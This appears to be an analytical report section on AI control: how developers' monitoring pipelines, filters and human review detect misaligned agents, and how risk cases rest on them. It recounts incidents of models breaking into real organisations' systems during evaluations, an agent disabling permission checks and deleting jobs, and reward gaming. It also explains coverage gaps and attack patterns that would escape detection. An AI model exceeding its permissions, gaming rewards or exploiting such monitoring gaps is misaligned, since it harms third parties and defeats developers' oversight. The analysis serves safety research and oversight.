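AI developers publish risk reports to explain why they consider the danger from their models acceptable. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asks whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. The answers correspond roughly to *a* and to *s* × (1 − *D*) in the earlier formula. Anthropic quantifies parts of the second answer but gives no overall figure for it.

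### How a transcript reaches a person

The recall figures in the previous section are for two offline monitors, neither of which reads everything. The table shows what they read in April. Extended thinking is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads only the completion | Monitor that also reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent tools | Every completion with extended thinking | 25% of the steps in which the agent acts |
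| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of completions with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | – | A further 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Its 25% sampling rate lets it see more than 25% of actions, because the prompt at each step contains the session so far. If it skips a harmful action, it can still see that action when it samples a later step. If the sampling is independent at each step, a harmful action followed by four more actions has a 76% chance of reaching the monitor (1 − 0.75^5). A harmful action at the end of a session has only a 25% chance, unless the first monitor flags it.

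In April the pipeline did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks for a reward. Separate monitors covered reinforcement learning. In late August, Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a new classifier to them. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

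Anthropic argues that gaps in coverage probably act like a fixed reduction in recall, because Mythos Preview and earlier models did not name the pipeline's main weaknesses when asked to guess them. If harmful acts were concentrated in the gaps, *D* would be lower. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards depend significantly on "security by obscurity". According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, a researcher working inside Anthropic defeated the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to defeat them. This is less reassuring if models need to write down less of their planning, as AISI's results suggest they do.

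### The second stage

Flags go to a second stage that removes common kinds of false alarm. This stage discards about 95% of flags from the monitor that reads prompts. A tool then summarises the rest and passes on the most worrying transcripts, about 30 a week from this monitor. Researchers read around 50 transcripts a week in total. If the monitors raise 100,000 flags a week, as Pistillo and colleagues estimate, a 95% filter would leave 5,000. Researchers would read about one in a hundred of those, so the tool's choice of transcripts matters about as much as the filter.

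Anthropic tested the second stage by inserting five transcripts, written by its staff for an exercise, into a day of ordinary traffic. The stage forwarded four of them, or 80%, but with only five cases the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99.5%. The earlier worked example required a *D* of 0.99, and therefore a filter recall of 99.8%. With none missed, it would take about 1,500 planted transcripts to show a recall that high, though 29 would be enough to show 90%.

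Anthropic did not run this test on flags from the completion-only monitor. It also updates the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, so the 80% may describe filters that are no longer in use. In actual use, the second stage did not forward two real incidents that the monitor had flagged.

In the pipeline's last step, the response, staff report a strange case on the company's internal messaging system and decide how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem than for a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. But the first sign of a dangerous plan may look like one of those rare failures. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model or find an effective remedy.

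### How much the April report relies on monitoring

Anthropic considered six ways a misaligned model inside the company could help cause a later catastrophe, and graded each safeguard against them as weak or moderate. The table compares the grades for monitoring and closely related safeguards with the grades for the evidence that the model would not attempt them.

| Route to harm | Monitoring | Model probably would not try |
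|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance in safety research | Weak | Moderate |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code that help later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Weak | Moderate |
| Copying itself out of the company and running on its own | Weak | Moderate |
| Running unapproved copies inside the company | Weak | Weak |

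For the last route, Anthropic gave a moderate grade to a narrower claim, that the model would not use such copies for harm. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Monitoring is clearly not the main support for that conclusion, since its grade does not exceed the grade for the model's good behaviour on any of the six routes.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of safeguard fail in different cases. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only under conditions that its alignment audit, a set of behavioural tests before release, did not reproduce. The audit missed the problem, but the monitoring caught the harmful behaviour. A developer needs this sort of independence to count both safeguards in its argument for low risk. However, this is only one example, and Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal what it was doing in other settings.

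### The August risk model

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, as The Next Web notes. Its argument about misalignment is more formal than the previous report's and concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model that the company calls Model 2.

Anthropic starts from the expected catastrophic harm that its models' misaligned computations would cause with all safeguards in place. It deals separately with deliberately engineered misalignment and with harm by routes it does not list. The list now has eight routes, after Anthropic added undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

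The remaining risk comes from three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists; unknown pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs; and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

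| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No grade | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, graded together with harm | Low, graded together with probability | Low |

Monitoring directly affects the last column, which corresponds to (1 − *D*). It also affects the other columns, because Anthropic's main evidence that severe misalignment is rare is that nobody has seen it. That inference depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

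The terms can therefore all be wrong together, much as two monitors can miss the same things. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and safeguards would fail to prevent 1% of its harm. The product is 0.01%. Now add a 5% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, in which case both terms would be 30%. That possibility contributes 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.45%, which is 45 times the original figure. Nearly all of the risk in this example comes from the chance that Claim 1 is false, so better recall on ordinary tests would hardly reduce the risk.

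Anthropic's terms are verbal grades, so it doesn't multiply them. According to thezvi, the claims together imply that the covered risk is very low, but Anthropic chose "low" because of its increased uncertainty. The blogger adds that the total couldn't have been better than "low" anyway, because Anthropic grades engineered misalignment by itself as "low".

The claims use phrases such as "unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", and none specifies a required recall, so readers can't tell how far a monitor's recall would have to fall before "likely to be mitigated" became false. A developer could make the argument testable by stating that threshold in advance.

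### From repeated attempts to mitigation

Claim 5.1 is the part of the argument that depends most on monitoring. It covers reversible harm from Anthropic's internal use of its models, apart from widespread underperformance. Anthropic considers four steps likely: the model tries several times to cause such harm, monitors see many of the attempts, the company detects at least one, and it then prevents or undoes the harm.

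Anthropic argues that irreversible harm would most likely come from a model copying itself out of the company or setting up lasting unapproved copies inside it, and that the company would probably stop either before a catastrophe. thezvi finds this unconvincing, particularly for a model that has already escaped.

The blogger also doubts the argument for reversible harm, because dangerous misalignment may look like the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If so, the monitor could flag a dangerous transcript and a reviewer could still mistake it for familiar misbehaviour. The third step then needs high reviewer recall as well as high monitor recall. A search after the fact can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of unauthorised access, one of which the company's first scan missed.

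The chain is weakest for unknown pervasive misalignment, where Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm. thezvi disputes even this, because misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown has by definition already escaped detection. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because the misalignment could still be detected between the first harmful act and the catastrophe.

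### Would an agent attack more than once?

In April, Anthropic gave a calculation for the first step. It assumed that a model decides independently at each good opportunity whether to attack, and found that such a model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice. It concluded that a model that attacked at all would probably do so several times.

With *n* opportunities and a probability *p* of attacking at each, the chance of exactly one attack is

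*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

This is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, so that the model attacks once on average. A lower *p* makes no attack more likely, and a higher *p* makes several attacks more likely. Putting 1/*n* into the formula gives (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1). For three opportunities that is 44%, and as *n* grows it falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37%, where *e* is the constant 2.718. However the model sets *p*, the chance of never attacking or attacking at least twice is therefore at least 56% with three opportunities and about 63% with many. (Anthropic's footnote omits the "1 −" from the start of its formula, but its percentages are right.)

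The calculation is correct, but the 63% combines two outcomes that are very different for a safety argument, "never" and "at least twice", and "never" makes up much of it. The developer instead needs to know how likely a second attack is once there has been a first. The table gives both figures for a large number of opportunities.

| Attacks expected on average | Exactly one attack | Never or at least twice | Chance of a second attack after a first |
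|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 42% |
| 3 | 15% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 97% |

At the rate Anthropic used as its worst case, a second attack follows a first only 42% of the time. That chance is even lower in the top row, where the model has a 91% chance of attacking either never or at least twice, but a model that does attack will almost always attack only once. A first attack is more likely than not to be followed by a second only when the model makes at least 1.26 attacks on average.

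Anthropic argues more convincingly that a model is unlikely to tune its attack rate so precisely. With a million good opportunities, an average between 0.1 and 3 attacks requires *p* to lie in the narrow range between one in ten million and three in a million. If nobody knows *p*, and every order of magnitude from one in a billion to one in ten is equally likely, a second attack would follow a first about 92% of the time.

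But with only ten good opportunities, the same assumption gives about 20%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many situations would lead the model to misbehave, and there may be far fewer of these than transcripts. If a kind of misalignment appears only in a situation that arises once, the model cannot make a second attempt. This is most likely with context-dependent misalignment, one of the kinds to which Anthropic applies the argument.

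Independence is also doubtful for a model that plans ahead, because it could wait for its best opportunity. Anthropic replies that Mythos Preview performed poorly on tests of careful and decisive action. Anthropic also makes an exception for an attack that changes the model's weights or instructions to discourage later attacks. The repeated-attempt argument therefore works fairly well for a model that misbehaves erratically in common situations, but poorly for one that misbehaves rarely and deliberately.

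### An end-to-end illustration

Even several attempts may not be enough if the chance of detecting each one is modest. Suppose that monitors cover 50% of attempts, the monitor has 90% recall, the filter passes on 80% of genuine flags and the reviewer recognises all of them. These numbers are an illustration. The recall figures resemble some of Anthropic's test results, but the company has published no end-to-end figure. The chance of detecting one attempt is

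0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

An attempt then escapes detection with probability 0.64. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of them escape is about 1.2% for ten attempts and about 0.7% for eleven, so it takes eleven attempts to reach a 99% chance of detecting at least one. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Detection per attempt | Attempts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
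| As above | 36% | 11 |
| Reviewer misses 30% of genuine cases | 25% | 16 |
| Monitors cover every attempt | 72% | 4 |
| Monitors read 0.2% of the traffic | 0.14% | About 3,200 |

The last row uses the April sampling rate for the less common kinds of traffic. In that traffic, the argument from repeated attempts works only for misbehaviour so frequent that people would probably notice it without a monitor.

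In practice, the number of attempts varies. If a model makes attempts at random, averaging three, the pipeline in the first row still has a 31% chance of detecting none of them, given that the model makes at least one. If the average is one, the chance is 52%. The chance falls below 1% only when the average reaches about 13.

In this calculation, a developer can guarantee independence only for the random sampling, because it draws the sample itself. It can't guarantee independence for the monitor or the filter, and if the filter always discards a certain kind of attempt, further attempts of that kind don't raise the chance of detection.

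After detecting one attempt, the developer must also find the others. If each attempt has a 36% chance of being detected, a model that keeps trying makes an average of 1.8 undetected attempts before the first detected one. Anthropic expects that its staff would search for similar actions and reverse them. This may work well for a flaw hidden in code, but it would be harder for research results that have already influenced a decision.

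### Why developers use judgement instead of a number

The calculation above leaves out some of the evidence. Anthropic points out that its staff review the model's work, know its common mistakes and don't take its claims at face value. Other engineers read the code later, and outside users report strange behaviour. These checks have no measured recall, but an estimate based only on the pipeline would be too pessimistic about *D* for any harm these people might notice.

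The attempt rate is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's pipeline found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about a rule-breaking action, or tried to make one harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. This figure would be a poor basis for estimating how often the model would attempt serious sabotage, because it counts only what the pipeline detected and Anthropic saw no link to a hidden goal. In 2025, Anthropic did not give a precise probability because of its limited understanding of the routes to harm. That reason still applies, since the categories in the August report do not supply the missing frequencies.

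A developer using judgement can also allow for the possibility that its whole argument is mistaken. Anthropic, for example, graded the risk "low" although its claims supported "very low". A company that only multiplied its estimates would have reported the lower grade.

These are good reasons to distrust a single number but weaker reasons to give no numbers at all. A developer could publish a range with its assumptions, including the chance that the developer's main claim is false. It could also give the attempt rate at which the safety target would be missed, as in the earlier example. A verbal grade is easier to defend later because no particular result contradicts it.

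thezvi makes a related complaint about the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, two of which Anthropic revised in the August report. The blogger expects a leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. A developer can revise a numerical requirement as well, but outsiders can see by how much.

Anthropic removed its detailed description of the monitoring gaps from the public April report to keep it out of future models' search results and training data. Exact coverage figures could also show a model where it is least likely to be seen. This risk justifies withholding some figures from the public, but not from outside reviewers who can keep them confidential.

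### What companies publish

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of agent output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Its fifth recommendation, a condition on the other four, is that the synthetic attacks resemble what a real attacker would do. The first three figures would be enough to calculate *D* for such attacks, and the delay would show whether detection came in time.

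The table compares these requests with Anthropic's April account of its monitoring and with the OpenAI figures discussed in earlier sections.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sampling rates for several kinds of traffic | More than 99.9% of agent traffic, but not certain cybersecurity tests |
| Synthetic attacks that reach a person | 4 of 5 in one test of the second stage | No share; the monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged |
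| Attacks that reviewers escalate | No figure | About 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, but no share |
| Delay | No figure | About 30 minutes to review, and a timeline for one incident |

OpenAI discloses more about coverage and speed, and Anthropic more about recall. Their monitors, agents and definitions differ, so an outsider can't use one company's figures to fill the gaps in the other's, and therefore can't calculate *D* for either.

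GovAI knew of no other developer that had published information, so outsiders apparently have no figures for Google, Meta or xAI. These companies may still monitor their agents well, but a safety case that outsiders can't read gives the public no reason for confidence.

Comparing companies by the faults they admit would also be a mistake. The blogger thezvi thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. If readers punish the developer that reports a filter recall of four in five, others will have a reason not to test their filters.

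### What outside reviewers can check

METR reviewed the August argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

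A review on these terms can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic presents, but verifying the monitors' stated recall or checking whether the filter drops genuine cases requires access to the pipeline. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic engaged them before it announced wider access for independent evaluators.

For its earlier *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic gave the redacted passages to METR, an outside reader, and to an internal Stress-Testing Team, and both commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly an independent judge of its own safety, but its criticism is useful. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that training may have improved the model's results on alignment tests without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

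Charnock and colleagues recommend going further, with embedded assessments in which outside evaluators get access much like an employee's. These would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems. This would largely resolve the conflict over secrecy, because evaluators could examine the gaps in coverage without making them public.

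Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has turned the idea into six claims that an evaluator could check (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). The first three are that monitors run in every internal deployment context, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, and that they can be trusted. A rogue internal deployment is an agent running inside the company but outside its developer's control.

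These claims match coverage, recall and the risk of collusion quite closely. The second claim still needs a number, because a monitor that detects 90% of such deployments and one that detects 99.9% could both seem to satisfy it. monika_j and Hobbhahn also leave out sandboxes and blocking, and focus on whether the company would notice an incident and properly disclose it. That is a sensible limit for a test of monitoring, but a safety target also depends on what happens after detection.

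Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a first trial inside OpenAI. Six evaluators will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The last two questions are directly relevant to *a* and *D*. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which parts of the pipeline the evaluators could not examine.

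Four months would also be long enough for a useful end-to-end test. If a company let evaluators plant ten realistic attacks a week without warning its reviewers, the test would include about 170 attacks. If the pipeline caught them all, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1.8% of such attacks. That is still above the 1% in the worked example, but far stronger than a result of four out of five.

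## Incidents: what deployed monitoring caught and missed

An incident tests the whole monitoring chain, from coverage to response, on real harm. In most of the serious cases that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, monitoring failed because the activity never reached a monitor, not because a monitor misjudged it.

### Three months unnoticed, one day to find

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In each, a model that was supposed to attack a simulation found an internet connection left open by mistake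 and broke into a real organisation's systems.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. One automatic defence did work at the time, but it belonged to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It removed a malicious package less than an hour after one of the models had published it, though 15 systems had already run it.

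Monitoring failed at the coverage stage. Anthropic says that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A search found the incidents within a day, so the main problem was that nobody had looked. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that needed an hour to raise an alarm could still have stopped most of them early.

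This weakens part of the argument in Anthropic's August risk report, which treats the lack of observed severe misalignment as evidence that it is rare. thezvi objects that the company did not notice these incidents until events at another developer prompted it to look. The objection is fair, because a lack of observed misalignment is evidence only about the work that monitors cover.

### How rare the cases were, and what it cost to look

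In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

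Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, for incidents beyond the four it already knew about. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly presents this search as how Anthropic discovered the four.

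The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. But serious cases were far more common in the riskiest work. The first search found six in 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. In a test that AISI ran in July, with safeguards removed and internet access allowed, models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of 122 runs (8%), according to ai.rud.is. A developer that used one base rate for all its agents would badly underestimate the danger in some of their work.

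The same concentration also affects random audits. A team that read 50 transcripts a week, drawn at random from all 481 million, would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance of opening one of the seven in a year. If the team drew only from the 141,006 cybersecurity runs, its chance of opening one of the six would be about 11%.

The first scan removed 98% of the transcripts, but people reading the rest at five minutes each would still have needed about 380 working years. Only a model could read that many, so the result depends on the model's recall. The search found all four known incidents, which shows, at 95% confidence, only that it catches more than about 47% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. Because the first scan looked for internet access, the search provides little evidence about sabotage inside the company.

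### What a 0.2% sample can detect

Anthropic attributes August's higher misalignment grade to increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to ai.rud.is, all of these incidents occurred in traffic that Anthropic's offline monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

That is doubtful. The blogger quotes no passage to support it. The August report's description of the sampling rates, as quoted by thezvi, gives 0.2% for "other internal API traffic" with signs of tool use and doesn't mention evaluations. Also, one of the incidents happened in AISI's tests, not Anthropic's.

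If the rate did apply, the protection would depend on what the system sampled. If it sampled whole runs, even a perfect monitor would have had a 0.2% chance of checking any given run and a 1.4% chance of checking at least one of the seven. The earlier worked example required a 99% chance of detection.

If it sampled single steps, it would have many chances to catch a long attack. In one incident, according to Anthropic, the model took 474 steps between starting to attack unrelated machines and stopping when it recognised a real company. A 0.2% sample would have had a 61% chance of including at least one of those steps. But the first sampled step would come after 500 steps on average, so sampling could help with a slow attack but would hardly help with a quick one.

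### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the first three incidents. The table lists the incident with four runs as one case.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
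| Offline monitor | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have flagged it |

The classifiers in the top row had perfect recall because they block offensive security work in general. The instructions for the exercise triggered them before the model had done anything. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they raise too many false alarms to be usable there.

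Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the attacks. In the third, it would have blocked so few actions that the agent would have needed about 290 actions on average to reach the session limit of twenty refusals. Anthropic suggests that the attack looked like an ordinary exercise and that auto mode's instructions were to allow such exercises.

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's mistaken account of its situation. The 1% is about the share of ordinary traffic that the April version of this monitor flagged, so the run would not have stood out. Anthropic says the monitor would probably also have missed the internal model's attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Monitoring could easily have caught one of the three incidents instead of two, and even two out of three is consistent with a true recall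 as low as 14%.

### Work that no monitor covered

The Hugging Face incident was also a failure of coverage, since OpenAI's monitors covered more than 99.9% of its agent traffic but not the evaluations behind the break-in. Such a high percentage can be misleading. In Anthropic's records, serious cases were about 3,000 times as common in its cybersecurity runs as in the transcripts of the larger search. If harmful attempts were concentrated to the same degree in an unmonitored 0.1% of traffic, about three-quarters of them would go unmonitored. Developers therefore need a coverage requirement for each kind of work, and the strictest should apply where agents practise attacks with their safeguards removed.

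Another incident was discovered only through the damage it caused. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI.

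Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. That matters for the safety target because a developer has to know whether an incident was an accident or sabotage before using it to estimate the rate of either. Developers should therefore log agents' work even where no monitor reads the log. The deletion was conspicuous, but probably nobody would have noticed if the agent had copied data or slightly altered an experiment.

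### Eleven months without a filter or a log

The longest known gap was in monitoring people's use of models rather than agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

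A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging of flags, which could have revealed that the blocking was off, so this was a common-cause failure. Anthropic later had a model check every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

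The harm was therefore probably small, but for eleven months the classifiers' detection probability on this traffic was zero. A developer can catch this kind of failure with little effort by sending one staged request through each platform every day and raising an alarm if no flag comes back. It could also treat a long run without flags as a warning. The count of zero over millions of exchanges should have looked wrong, because a working classifier would very likely have flagged some of the more than a thousand transcripts that the later check flagged.

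Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was open. It has since raised the risk grade in that report from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. A calculation of *D* can allow for undiscovered gaps. Suppose monitoring catches 99% of harmful attempts when it works, but there is a 5% chance that it is switched off for the relevant traffic without anyone knowing. The expected detection probability is then about 94%, and the share of missed attempts is about six times the share allowed in the worked example.

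### What the pipelines did surface

Monitoring has also worked. In the OpenAI incident described at the start, the monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person was reading the case three minutes later, though the response after that was slower. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen accounts against its customers and caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

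After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. They found that models had exploited several faults in the test environments, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere. In runs that used the company's own sandbox tools, they found no model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems.

Anthropic's checks on training have probably prevented more harm. In February, the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat.

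By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could review the ones these checks flagged. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so those faulty environments stayed in training longer. Better recall wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the monitor had already flagged the environments.

Many of the problems that monitoring found were common or recurring, as sampling theory would predict, while the evaluation incidents were rare and happened where there was little monitoring.

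### What incidents can and cannot show

The next table sorts the main cases by the stage that failed.

| Case | What brought it to light | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in Anthropic's evaluations | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Coverage |
| Fourth incident | Preparing transcripts for METR | Coverage, then the first search |
| Hugging Face break-in | Something other than OpenAI's monitors, which did not run | Coverage |
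| Deleted jobs | The damage | Coverage and logging |
| Biological classifiers switched off | Something other than a flag, since the platforms logged none | Coverage and logging |
| OpenAI's monitored agent | The monitor | Response |
| Faulty training environments | Automated monitors | Human review |

Coverage failed in five of the seven cases, which is good evidence that it fails in practice and that a developer should check it before spending heavily on a more accurate monitor. But coverage doesn't necessarily cause five-sevenths of all failures. A developer can discover a gap in coverage by checking the settings, but when a monitor reads a harmful transcript and passes it, usually nothing draws attention to the mistake. Incidents therefore probably understate how often monitors and filters miss.

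Known incidents also can't establish a miss rate because, like tests on cases people had noticed, they leave out the misses nobody noticed. If a monitor has flagged 20 real incidents and people know of five it missed, the miss rate is 20% if it missed no others, but 71% if people discover only one in ten missed incidents.

The public record also omits some known cases. According to The Next Web, Claude objected in its review of the August report that Anthropic had redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment.

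### What Anthropic has changed

Before July, Anthropic's evaluations of this kind had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused the evaluations, added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, and strengthened isolation for high-risk tests. It has asked outside organisations to follow similar rules when they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

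These rules affect every term in the earlier formula. Evaluators should tell the model which targets are off limits and confirm that the task can be solved, because models often look for other routes when it can't. That should reduce the number of harmful attempts, *a*. They should also run tests without internet access by default and check the isolation each time, which reduces the chance *s* that an attempt does serious harm. To raise *D*, they should give a monitor the limits of the exercise and have it alert a person and end the run if the model crosses them.

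The changes seem well chosen, since any one of several layers could have prevented the July incidents. The new classifier's effectiveness is less certain. Anthropic says it reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but the company built it after studying them, so new attacks would be a better test. The wider offline monitoring still doesn't cover some internal use, and Anthropic would have to say what that use includes.

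### Assessors inside the company

An outsider who tested the models through their public interface would not have seen any of these gaps. This is the main argument for embedded assessment, which Charnock and colleagues recommend. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The fourth Anthropic incident offers some direct support. Staff found it because they had to prepare material for an outside investigator, before the investigation began. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

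Earlier assessments had much narrower terms. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

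The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this has drawbacks. Evaluators may see trade secrets, their findings may cause legal or reputational trouble, and staff have to spend time helping them. Vetting evaluators and limiting what they can take off site would address the risk to trade secrets. The legal and reputational risk is harder to address, because findings that embarrass the company are often the ones that outsiders most need. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the report and could say when a redaction affects its conclusions.

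Even an evaluator who read all of Anthropic's monitoring logs would not have found the agents that deleted the jobs, because those agents left no entries in them. To find such gaps, evaluators would also need records from outside the monitoring system, such as the cluster's own list of who started and deleted each job.
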